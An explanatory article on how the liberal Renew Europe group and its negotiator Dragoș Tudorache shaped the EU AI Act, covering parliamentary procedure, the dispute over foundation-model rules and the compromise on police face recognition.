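# Renew Europe in the European Parliament's making of the AI Act

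## The liberal group, its negotiator and the committee that came first

Renew Europe is the liberal and centrist group in the European Parliament, where members sit by political family rather than by country. In the Parliament elected in 2019, Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from Renew Europe, and Brando Benifei, an Italian from the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), were the two members who negotiated the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Three disputes split the Parliament, and at times Renew Europe too, before the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. They were over what rules to set for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, whether the police may identify people by their faces in public places, and how much the law should burden business. The last dispute reopened when the EU amended the Act in 2026.

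### A group in the middle

In June 2019 the leaders of the ALDE group's national delegations renamed it Renew Europe, echoing a campaign slogan. ALDE Party's *ALDE Group becomes Renew Europe* gave its size as 108 members from 22 countries. Much of the growth came from President Emmanuel Macron's French list and the Romanian alliance USR-PLUS, and The Parliament Magazine expected these gains to make the liberals kingmakers. The group also included Germany's Free Democrats (FDP), Austria's NEOS and two Dutch parties that compete for votes at home, the VVD, on the right of Dutch liberalism, and D66, on its left.

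For decades the two largest groups, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the S&D, could pass a law between them. In 2019 they lost that majority. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *The 9th European legislature, a new political landscape* gives their joint share as 54% of the seats in 2014 and under 45% five years later. After the British members left in 2020 the chamber shrank to 705 seats. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Europe after the elections* has the distribution for April 2024, a month after the final vote on the AI Act:

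| Group | Position | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | Left | 37 |
| S&D | Centre-left | 139 |
| Greens/EFA | Green and regionalist | 71 |
| Renew Europe | Liberal and centrist | 102 |
| EPP | Centre-right | 176 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | Conservative right | 69 |
| Identity and Democracy (ID) | Nationalist right | 49 |
| Others | Mostly unattached | 62 |

A majority of all members of the Parliament was 353 votes. The three groups on the left had 247 and the three on the right had 294, so neither side could win alone. Renew Europe and the left together had 349, and a few unattached members could supply the missing four. Renew Europe, the EPP and the ECR together had 347. The liberals could therefore side with the left on civil liberties and with the right on the costs of regulation, and come close to a majority each time.

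The liberals were not indispensable, though. The EPP, the S&D and the Greens together then had 410 of the 751 seats, so Renew Europe's *ALDE plus Renaissance plus USR win most seats* (2019) was overstating when it declared a solid pro-European coalition "impossible" without the group. The liberals did hold the middle, since the median member from left to right was one of them. The political scientist Simon Hix, in an analysis for the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2024), found that the median moved into the EPP for the first time at the 2024 election. The Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS (2024)) likewise describes the kingmaker's role as passing from Renew Europe to the EPP that year.

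### How the bill became law

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. It proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Parliament and the Council, in which the governments of the member states sit, each work out their own version of a proposal and then have to agree on a single text.

In the Parliament, a committee takes charge of the bill and appoints a rapporteur, who drafts the Parliament's position and later defends it against the governments. The other political groups each appoint a shadow rapporteur to follow the bill and negotiate amendments. In a 2022 interview with the Washington think tank CSIS, *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, Tudorache said that a rapporteur can rewrite the Commission's text at will if enough of the groups support the result. The committee votes first, followed by the plenary,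 which is all the members together. The rapporteur then takes the plenary's text as a mandate into the trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission. The Parliament and the Council hold a final vote on the outcome.

The AI Act took almost three years to go through these stages. The committee voted on 11 May 2023, with 84 in favour, 7 against and 12 abstaining, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The plenary gave its mandate on 14 June. The trilogue ended late on 8 December, after three days of nearly continuous talks, and the Parliament adopted the law on 13 March 2024.

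The Commission's proposal set duties according to the risk posed by a system's intended use. Tudorache described the scheme to CSIS as a pyramid. The tip consists of practices that the law forbids, such as manipulating people with subliminal techniques. The next level is high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. These are legal, but the provider must document how they work, explain them to users and enter them in a European database. A smaller third level carries only transparency duties, and its standard example is the deepfake, a synthetic image or recording of a real person. Everything else, such as spam filters, stays free of new rules. Tudorache put that bottom layer at 80 to 90 percent of all AI.

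### Tudorache and the special committee

Tudorache became a judge in Romania in 1997 and later worked for international missions in Kosovo and for the Commission, according to the OECD's profile *Dragoș Tudorache*. Between 2015 and 2017 he held several posts, including minister of the interior, in the government of Dacian Cioloș, who later became Renew Europe's first president. He won his seat in 2019 and has since left the Parliament. Romania Insider's *Romanian member of the European Parliament spearheading EU's regulation of AI* dates his interest in AI to 2015, when he read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on what might happen if machines became more intelligent than humans.

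Once elected, Tudorache pushed for a special committee on AI and became its chair. The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) started work in September 2020 and finished eighteen months later. *AIDA Adopts Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (Pingen, 2022) summarises its task as studying how AI would affect the European economy, examining how other countries were handling it, and proposing a course for the EU. The committee held hearings and wrote a report, but it had no power over legislation. The introduction to *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Lin, 2024), a set of interviews in a New York University law journal, is therefore mistaken in saying that AIDA "crafted" the AI Act. Tudorache called the committee "a good place to educate ourselves as legislators".

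Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, wrote the report. In his first draft, he presented AI as a race that Europe was losing and warned that the continent would become a colony of China unless it relaxed its privacy rules, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Bertuzzi (2022) recounts in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence* that members from the left to the centre forced him to remove the calls for GDPR reform. The line about a colony also disappeared. Besides the chair, Renew Europe had the Estonian Andrus Ansip as its shadow rapporteur and the German Svenja Hahn as its coordinator on the committee.

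The plenary adopted the report as a resolution on 3 May 2022. The summary in the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022) describes a roadmap to 2030, much of it about money, skills and networks. The report recommended that the EU regulate uses of AI in proportion to their risk, rather than the technology itself. The EU should legislate through regulations, which apply directly in every member state, and enforce them uniformly. It should spare small firms, start-ups and researchers unnecessary paperwork, and public research money should not fund mass surveillance or social scoring. The report also backed regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out AI under a regulator's supervision.

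The resolution passed by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. Renew Europe voted 95 to 1 in favour, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*. Nobody in the EPP or the S&D voted against. Nearly all of the ECR abstained, and most of the Left voted no. Such a wide majority was easier to reach because Voss's text took no position on facial recognition, the hardest question.

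It is unclear how much AIDA's report influenced the AI Act. On the day of the vote, Hahn said she wanted its main points in the law, according to Rhawi's *European Parliament endorses Roadmap to make the EU an Artificial Intelligence leader*. But the two recommendations that most resemble the Act, regulation by risk and the sandboxes, cannot have originated with AIDA, because they were already in the Commission's proposal, published a year before AIDA's report. The plea to spare researchers is more likely to have had an influence, since the committee text of May 2023 exempted research activities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. So is the plea for uniform enforcement, because the Parliament's negotiators soon proposed a stronger European board to oversee the rules. Even in these cases the link is uncertain. France, which chaired the Council's talks in the first half of 2022,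 was strengthening the same board at the same time, as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) records. Parliamentary officials told Bertuzzi that nobody should exaggerate the link between the two files.

AIDA's clearer legacy was the experience it gave the political groups' lead negotiators on the AI Act. Peter Ide-Kostic, a Parliament official who worked for the committee, explains in Lin's collection that the groups chose them partly for that experience.

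### Two committees and two rapporteurs

From the spring of 2021, the Parliament's committees spent seven months disputing who should have the bill. More than one had a claim because the Commission had based the text on two articles of the EU treaties, one on the internal market and one on data protection, so it covered both products and rights. On 1 December 2021 the chairs of the political groups split the lead between the committee for the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) and the one for civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE), as Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported. The legal affairs committee (JURI) got the exclusive say on some parts, including transparency duties and human oversight. Seven committees worked on the bill, counting those that only gave opinions.

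Benifei, a socialist, became rapporteur for the internal market committee (IMCO), and Tudorache, a liberal, for the civil liberties committee (LIBE). Ide-Kostic says the groups chose this arrangement deliberately because people associate rights with the left and markets with the right, and each man would bring his own instincts to a subject associated with the other side. Each answered to his own committee, but they signed one draft and negotiated together, so neither could make much progress without the other.

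*Inside the EU's rocky path to regulate artificial intelligence*, written early in 2022 for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed that the arrangement sidelined the EPP, the largest group in the Parliament. It predicted that the centre-right would try to lure the liberals towards more business-friendly rules. The prediction was sensible given the number of seats each group held, and it matched a difference of emphasis among Renew Europe's own negotiators.

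Hahn, an FDP member, was the group's shadow rapporteur in IMCO. Her statement on the AIDA report had addressed innovation and support for start-ups and small firms first, then civil rights and consumer protection. In the legal affairs committee, the group's lead negotiator was Karen Melchior, a Dane. That committee finished its opinion in September 2022. According to Melchior's *AI Act*, it asked that volunteers who publish open-source code be exempt from most duties unless they sold a service or support. It also asked that people have the right to know when AI is in use, to receive an explanation of its decisions, and to complain, alone or as a group. Melchior called the protection of citizens her highest priority and wanted more prohibitions than the opinion contained, including one on biometric mass surveillance.

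### What the draft of April 2022 settled

Tudorache and Benifei published their draft report on 20 April 2022, less than three months after the two committees' first joint meeting. They managed this by limiting the report to points on which they "could easily agree", in the words of the explanatory statement (European Parliament, 2022).

The draft added predictive policing, the use of software to forecast who will commit a crime, to the banned practices, on the ground that it violates the presumption of innocence. It expanded the list of high-risk uses to include systems that influence or count votes, shape children's development, sort patients by urgency or decide who can get health or life insurance. Public authorities would have to register the high-risk systems they use, and people would have to be told when such a system helped to make a decision about them. A new chapter gave them legal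 remedies. The Commission could enforce the law itself if an infringement affected three or more member states.

The draft also benefited industry by changing the Commission's proposed requirement for "error-free" training data into an aim for providers to pursue as far as possible.

In its first reaction, *A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations*, AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that studies automated decisions, welcomed the right to complain and the duty to register. It objected that the ban on predictive policing covered only some uses, that private companies did not have to register their uses of AI, and that the limits on biometric recognition in public stayed as narrow as the Commission had made them. The rapporteurs had left biometric recognition and the sandboxes out because they had not resolved them, according to IAPP's *MEPs finalized draft artificial intelligence proposal*.

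Tudorache also had aims of his own that the joint draft did not meet. He told CSIS that leaving enforcement to national authorities, as the Commission proposed, was a mistake. Companies had faced 27 interpretations of the GDPR, and he did not want the same to happen with the AI Act. His amendments called for a central European office in which companies and users of the technology would take part. He also wanted providers to check their own compliance, while others in the Parliament wanted outside inspectors to do it. He presented both ideas as ways to keep regulation from stifling innovation, which he called his big objective "as a liberal politician".

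The two committees debated the draft on 11 May 2022, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'* shows where disputes would arise. Several S&D members announced amendments to ban biometric recognition in public spaces. Voss, of the EPP, warned against hindering AI development, and his Irish colleague Deirdre Clune wanted some definitions reworked. Tudorache defended a broad definition of AI, arguing that a narrow one would leave gaps. Thousands of amendments from all the groups followed.

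General-purpose AI, meaning systems without a single fixed use, hardly came up. The draft declined to exempt it but proposed no rules for it either, as Open Future's *IMCO-LIBE draft report* pointed out. In the May debate Tudorache told the companies that make such systems that they "need not worry" about a regulatory burden. According to his later account in Lin's collection, the Parliament's negotiators had decided by the autumn to write a special regime for these systems.

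## Rules for foundation models, from the April 2023 letter to the final compromise

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems into a pyramid of risk by their intended use, such as ranking job applicants or filtering spam. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, can do both and also write computer code. Because it has no particular intended use, the proposal did not settle where ChatGPT or its underlying model belonged on the pyramid.

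The governments had seen the gap before ChatGPT appeared. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) describes three successive attempts to fill it in the Council. Slovenia's version left general-purpose AI outside the law until someone sold or used it for a regulated purpose. France then proposed some duties for general-purpose AI that could be used as a high-risk system or as part of one, and the Czech presidency wanted such AI to meet all the high-risk requirements.

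All three versions still based their rules on how AI is used. That is awkward when one company makes the model and another decides how to use it. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's GPT-4 cannot say what text OpenAI trained the model on, and it cannot retrain the model if the results are biased.

The Parliament chose to regulate the model as well. According to Inside Privacy, it defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. GPT-4 is a foundation model in this sense, and ChatGPT is an application that runs on it.

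### The letter of April 2023

On 17 April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament published an open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. Three belonged to the EPP, three to the Greens, and two each to the S&D, the ECR and Renew Europe (Tudorache and Svenja Hahn). Ten of the twelve were writing Parliament's text of the AI Act as rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs, and the other two had drafted opinions on it for other committees.

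The signatories promised to put rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" into the AI Act. They asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a global summit to agree on first principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. They wanted the leaders of the Trade and Technology Council, an EU-US forum, to prepare the summit's agenda. They also urged undemocratic countries to show restraint, and AI laboratories to talk more to regulators and keep control of what they were building.

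A few weeks earlier the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had published a letter calling for a six-month moratorium on developing powerful systems. The twelve members shared some of its concerns but found some of its statements alarmist. They said they agreed with its "core message", which they took to be that AI needed political attention. But its main demand was the moratorium, which the members did not call for.

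The signatories kept their promise within a month, when the committees' text of 11 May 2023 included duties for foundation models. The plenary adopted the text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The letter probably did not create the policy, since by Tudorache's account the negotiators had settled on a special regime the previous autumn. But it publicly committed members, from the Greens to the conservative right, to that policy.

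The letter is harder to connect with the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, around the time that the G7 published a code of conduct and Biden issued an executive order on AI. The members had written to von der Leyen and Biden, not to the British government, and the similar subject is not evidence that their letter influenced the summit.

### Tudorache on risk and on other countries

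In May 2022 Tudorache told the makers of general-purpose AI that they did not need to worry. But on a visit to Washington in September 2023, he told Axios (2023) that Europe could not afford to leave foundation models unregulated, "whether the big companies like it or not".

He drew his main argument from social media. He said the EU had passed its privacy law early but relied on a voluntary code on misinformation for much of the rest, and had concluded six or seven years later that voluntary compliance achieved nothing. He therefore saw the commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies as a good start and a stopgap, dependent on the companies' self-discipline and "their own moral compass". The comparison is a good argument for penalties, but it helps less in deciding what exactly a developer should have to do, which became the harder question in November.

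After the negotiators had agreed on the Act, he told Governance Intelligence that most technologies change one sector or another, while AI changes economic and social relations and politics all at once, so "you cannot leave unchecked" such a technology. The April letter had warned of a widening gap between AI's development and "our ability to steer it", but he did not base his argument on machines escaping human control.

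On global governance, he expected the United States to move closer to the EU's position. He told Axios that Congress was now having the conversations the Parliament had had three years earlier. He guessed that American law might go sector by sector but that the result would "not be very different from ours". He also rejected the view of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, that the EU had moved too fast. Convergence has been slow. In November 2026 the EU was still trying to persuade the United States to support a global pact, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

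Tudorache has continued to speak about AI since he left the Parliament in 2024. That September, in CSIS's *The European Perspective on AI Governance with Dragoș Tudorache*, he discussed the balance between innovation and regulation, the future of the EU's AI Office and AI's energy use. Burcă reports in *Dragoș Tudorache tells young people that artificial intelligence should be viewed with optimism* that he later told an audience of young people to view AI with optimism but also with clear rules. As a rapporteur, he had defended much the same combination.

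### What Article 28b asked of developers

The Parliament put its duties for foundation models into a new Article 28b, and providers had to meet them before releasing a model. Foundation models did not become high-risk systems by default (Sidley, *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI*, 2023), so they avoided the law's heaviest requirements unless somebody built them into a high-risk product.

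The European Parliament text first required the provider to show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced the reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. A model can have thousands of uses, so there were many such risks to foresee. The provider also had to document any risks it could not remove.

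The second required providers to use only datasets under suitable controls. Providers had to examine whether the sources were appropriate and whether the data was biased, and correct for bias where needed.

The third required the model to reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life. Interpretability means that people can understand how the model arrives at its output, and corrigibility means that they can correct the model. The provider had to check this through extensive testing and through evaluations involving independent experts. The article referred providers to the state of the art and to future guidance on benchmarks instead of specifying the appropriate levels.

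Developers had to apply standards for reducing energy use and waste, but only once such standards existed. They also had to build models so that their energy and resource use could be measured and logged.

Developers also had three administrative duties. They had to write technical documentation and intelligible instructions for the companies that would build on the model, and keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years. They had to run a quality management system, with some freedom to experiment in how they did so. Finally, they had to register the model in an EU database.

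Developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, had extra duties. They had to make sure users knew they were dealing with AI, and train the model with adequate safeguards against producing illegal content, without harming freedom of expression. They also had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. This would give authors and publishers a way to find out whether a company had used their work, but the company would need to know which parts of its data were under copyright.

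A neighbouring article covered high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, that directly incorporated another company's foundation model. The model's provider had to supply the technical documentation, access and help that the system's developer needed to comply.

Article 28b had no size threshold. A start-up with one modest model faced the same obligations as OpenAI, and so did a developer who gave a model away under an open-source licence, even though the Parliament exempted other open-source components from its rules. A company could meet the documentation duties with enough work, but it was much less clear how anyone would prove that a large language model was sufficiently interpretable.

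### The deadlock of November 2023

In the trilogue the Parliament gave up a single list of duties for all providers. After the session of 24 October 2023 the negotiators were close to a tiered approach, with the strictest duties for the most powerful models. Spain, which then chaired the Council, circulated a draft on 5 November. As Kohn and van Neerven describe it, every provider would document its model's abilities and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also register them, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. But the Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

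At a technical meeting a few days later, France and Germany, with Italy's support, opposed any binding rules for foundation models. The Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kohn and van Neerven date the meeting to 9 November, but IAPP and Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) date it to Friday, 10 November. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, told IAPP that when he left the room he would have put the chance of success at 10 percent at most. Tudorache called foundation models the "most difficult" of the open issues and said he wanted neither to under-regulate nor to over-regulate them.

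The three governments set out their position in a joint paper on 18 November. Its central claim, quoted by TechInformed, was that the law dealt with the uses of AI and "not the technology as such". Under their proposal, developers would follow a code of conduct and publish model cards, which are data sheets on a model's properties and limits. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the cards would include intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would write guidelines. Sanctions would come only after repeated breaches of the code. Table.Media reports that the governments presented the scheme as an interim solution, in place of untested norms.

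This position had considerable merit. The Commission had itself proposed the principle of regulating uses, and the Parliament had endorsed it in the AIDA resolution only eighteen months earlier. Uses would stay regulated under the paper, so the law would still cover ChatGPT, though not GPT-4, as Meyer (2023) explains in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*. The complaint about untested norms was also fair, because much of Article 28b relied on standards and tests that nobody had yet written, and a flawed code is easier to correct than a flawed regulation.

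The governments also had companies to protect. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were trying to catch up with American firms that had far more computing power, money, data and talent, and compliance costs burden a small firm more than they burden Google. Meyer notes that Mistral's lobbying was led by its co-founder Cédric O, who had been Macron's digital minister until the previous year, and that SAP and Bosch backed Aleph Alpha. These connections may explain when the governments changed their minds, but they do not make the governments' argument wrong.

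The argument was weaker against the tiered plan then under discussion than against Article 28b. Kohn and van Neerven observe that the strictest tier would have applied mainly to the leading providers, most of them outside Europe, whereas the proposed code would have involved both large and small providers, according to Reuters. Leaving foundation models out of the law would also have shifted work onto the many European firms that build applications, since they would have been responsible for faults they could neither see nor repair.

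The Parliament's negotiators refused. Voss wrote that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". Table.Media reported that the shadow rapporteurs called off a meeting planned for 20 November. A week later the Parliament made a more detailed offer, which Agence Europe describes in *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The Parliament would accept a code of conduct if the law also obliged every developer to pass on the technical information other companies needed. Models posing systemic risks would face binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental impact. The criteria for choosing those models could change with the technology, and models used in basic research could be exempt. Spain replied that it did not intend to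 go beyond codes of conduct.

Renew Europe was nominally on both sides of this dispute. Macron's party governed France and the FDP belonged to the German coalition, while Tudorache was leading the resistance in the Parliament. The group's French and German members did not necessarily agree with their governments. Hahn, of the FDP, had signed the April letter promising rules for foundation models. The reports on the deadlock by IAPP, Agence Europe and Meyer quote neither her nor any French member of the group, so they do not show whether the paper divided Renew Europe.

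### The final compromise

Most of the eventual solution came from a Commission text of 19 November. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", required documentation from all providers, and added duties for models with systemic risk, which would initially be identified by computing power. It also provided for codes of practice but did not mention sanctions. The negotiators agreed on this basis in the December session.

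Article 51 of the final Act sets out which general-purpose models are classified as having systemic risk. Article 53 lists the duties for all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for those with systemic risk. Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk from the most capable models that is large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole.

| Subject | Article 28b, June 2023 | Final Act: all general-purpose models | Final Act: extra duties for systemic risk |
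|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None | None | Presumed above 10^25 training operations |
| Risks | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks | No general duty | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Testing | Evaluation with independent experts | Document tests and results | Evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks |
| Security and incidents | Appropriate cybersecurity | No general duty | Protect the model; report serious incidents |
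| Training data | Check sources and biases; summarise copyrighted data (generative AI only) | Adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of training content | Nothing further |
| Documentation | For companies building on the model | For those companies, and for authorities on request | More detail on evaluations |
| Energy | Reduce and log consumption | Document known or estimated consumption | Nothing further |
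| Registration | EU database | None | Notify the Commission |
| Codes of practice | None | A way to show compliance | A way to show compliance |

Most of what the Parliament had asked of every developer now applies only to the largest models. The requirements for interpretability and corrigibility were dropped. Open-source developers do not have to supply the documentation unless their model poses a systemic risk. The copyright rules became broader, since the summary must describe the training content in general, not only the copyrighted part. The Parliament also got fines for breaking the rules and a threshold written into the law, which the Commission can update. The three governments got their codes, but as a way to comply with binding duties rather than a substitute for them.

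The threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from), and then by six. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. The version with 70 billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations and puts it below the threshold. The law therefore presumes that the larger model poses a systemic risk, but not the smaller one. However, a provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable.

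The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

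## Face recognition in public places, from a full ban to a ban with exceptions

Remote biometric identification means recognising people from a distance by their faces or other bodily traits, such as the way they walk. Police can do it live, with software that compares everyone who passes a camera with a list of wanted people, or later, by searching recordings. In April 2021 the Commission proposed to ban live identification by the police in public places, with three exceptions. The police could use it to look for specific victims of crime, including missing children; to try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to look for suspects in 32 kinds of offence, if the maximum sentence was at least three years. A court or an independent authority would have to approve each use, but in an emergency the police could seek approval afterwards.

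EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, listed the proposal's weaknesses in *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* (2022). The ban did not cover searches of recordings, which the authorities carry out far more often than live scans. It also applied only to the police, so a supermarket or a local council could still identify people. In *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), EDRi added that the draft would have allowed cameras on every street to look for people smuggling exotic plants. The list of offences did include trafficking in endangered plants, but "every street" is an exaggeration, because the draft limited each use in time and place.

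### How Renew Europe came to support a ban

Tudorache at first opposed a full ban because he saw a legitimate role for face recognition in police work, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. Biometric Update dates his opposition to early 2022, while EDRi dates it to 2021. He changed his position in the spring of 2022. After meeting with Reclaim Your Face, a coalition campaigning against biometric surveillance, he promised to table amendments for a broader ban and called the technology "clearly highly intrusive". The coalition credits its own lobbying for the change but also mentions that he had heard from colleagues in most of the political groups.

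His amendments of June 2022 would have banned live identification by anyone, public or private, without exceptions. They did not cover identification from recordings. EDRi counted 24 members, including Benifei, who wanted to ban both. Only three members, all from the EPP, wanted no ban.

By September, Tudorache could report that a majority of Renew Europe supported the ban. His stated reason for backing it was that exceptions for the police would make "very difficult control and accountability". He also said that Europeans should be free of the risk of mass surveillance in public, and that most of the Parliament now supported a ban. A rapporteur needs a majority, so this last point may have mattered as much to him as the other two.

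Karen Melchior also wanted a ban. In September Svenja Hahn said only that talks were continuing, and her main intervention came after the deal with the governments. In May 2023 Biometric Update's *EU pols divided on AI Act as deadline nears* listed the EPP and some members of Renew Europe among those still uneasy about the proposed bans. On 11 May the two lead committees nevertheless backed the ban by 57 votes to 36, with 10 abstentions, according to a Pirate Party statement.

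### The plenary of June 2023

The committees' text banned live identification outright. It also banned searching recordings, except by police who were prosecuting a serious crime and had a court's authorisation (Pingen, 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*). Because that exception was a concession to the EPP, the other groups were surprised when, a week before the plenary, the EPP tabled amendments to restore the Commission's exceptions for live use as well.

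Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying* reports that, in the debate on 13 June, the French EPP member Geoffroy Didier accused the left and the centre of refusing to use AI to protect children, catch criminals and stop terrorists. The foundation AMBER Alert Europe supplied two figures for the argument about children: more than 250,000 are reported missing in the EU each year, and 76% of abducted children later found dead had been murdered within three hours. The second figure is a good reason to search fast, but it describes a very small share of the 250,000 and does not show that live face recognition would find the child.

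Tudorache told the chamber that "we don't want mass surveillance" and that such practices were "what China does, not us", according to the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023). He argued elsewhere that the text took account of security, since the police could still search recordings after a serious crime. Benifei said that the cameras had no proven benefit for safety. The Pirate Party member Patrick Breyer argued in *Historic vote* (2023) that the software has to scan everybody to find even one person, which is probably the best argument against exceptions.

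Breyer also cited false alarm rates of up to 99%, which are possible even with fairly accurate software. If 100,000 people walk through a station, one of them is wanted, and the software wrongly flags one innocent face in 1,000, it will flag about 100 innocent people and, at best, the wanted person. About 99% of its alarms will then be false.

The EPP's amendment on missing children, number 801, failed by 268 votes to 300, with 48 abstentions. A recital (an explanatory passage) on the benefits of live identification failed by 233 to 327, according to Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*.

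They also report that the Parliament endorsed the ban by 335 votes to 235, but give no amendment number. Because the 335 voted in favour, this was probably a vote on the ban itself, not on an EPP amendment. Among the separate votes listed in HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023), the best match is amendments 220 to 223, the committees' changes to the paragraph on live identification. The match is uncertain because EDRi puts the widest margin in the biometric votes at 94, which fits the vote on the recital but not the reported margin of 100.

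None of these sources breaks the 335 votes down by group, so they don't show how Renew Europe's members voted. A few liberals probably supported the exception for missing children, since AMBER Alert Europe, which had campaigned for it, says members of all parties did.

The plenary was less strict about automated behavioural surveillance, in which software looks for suspicious movements instead of identifying faces. It rejected a ban by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions. France, which Macron's party governed, had a direct interest in the result. The Irish Times reported that the French parliament had backed such a system in March to detect abandoned packages and dangerous crowding at the 2024 Paris Olympics.

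### The trilogue of 6 to 8 December

In October Tudorache told Fleming-Jones (2023, *EU AI Act nearing agreement despite three key roadblocks*) that three blocks of issues remained unresolved: foundation models, governance (including the level of fines), and exemptions for law enforcement. He acknowledged that the Parliament was divided on the exemptions. The EPP and others thought the ban went too far, he said, so the negotiators needed a compromise that could pass the Parliament. The division weakened his negotiating position, because the governments knew that many MEPs would vote for a text with exceptions.

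The final session began at about 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December and stopped 22 hours later. It resumed at 9 a.m. on Friday and ended shortly before midnight. *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023) gives the total as 37 hours, though others counted 36. According to Bloomberg's *Europe Puts Stake in the Ground With First Pact to Regulate AI* (2023), negotiators dozed off and used a coffee machine so heavily that it broke. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, did not want to give lobbyists a weekend to intervene.

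The first sitting produced the agreement on foundation models, and police use took up most of Friday. Tudorache had said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that the three blocks were linked and had to be solved in parallel, so this order was not what he had intended. The negotiators probably settled models first because the Commission had already drafted a compromise on them, whereas on live identification one side wanted a ban and the other wanted exceptions. Settling models first also left the Parliament with less to trade by Friday.

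In *The Member States' Wish List*, Henning published a text that the Council tabled during the talks, setting out the governments' demands. It allowed live identification for three purposes, including finding suspects in 19 kinds of offence. Police could search recordings without a court's permission, as long as they notified the authorities. They could also sort people by race, religion or political opinion if the trait had a direct link to a specific crime or threat.

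Who supported these demands is less certain. Henning repeats a report by the news site Euractiv that Tudorache backed them at least temporarily, as did Iratxe García Pérez, the Spanish leader of the S&D, while Benifei opposed them. The report about Tudorache may be right, but it is based on recollection. Euractiv's reporter, Luca Bertuzzi, depended on people who had been in the room, and he told Hendrix (2023), in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, that some were too exhausted to remember details from twelve hours earlier. The Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on counter-demands with more bans.

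The Parliament gave up its full ban on live identification and its ban on emotion recognition by police and border guards. The governments accepted a requirement for court approval, a fixed list of crimes and limits on searching recordings. They also accepted bans on emotion recognition at work and in schools and on building face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. Agence Europe called the result on security a victory for the Council. In its press release that night, Renew Europe named the rules for foundation models, stronger enforcement and the ban on predictive policing as its gains, and left out face recognition. Hahn's statement in the release was about small companies and innovation.

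### What the final Act allows

| | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police | Ban with three exceptions | Full ban | Ban with three exceptions |
| Suspects the police may look for live | 32 kinds of offence, maximum sentence at least three years | None | 16 kinds of offence, maximum sentence at least four years |
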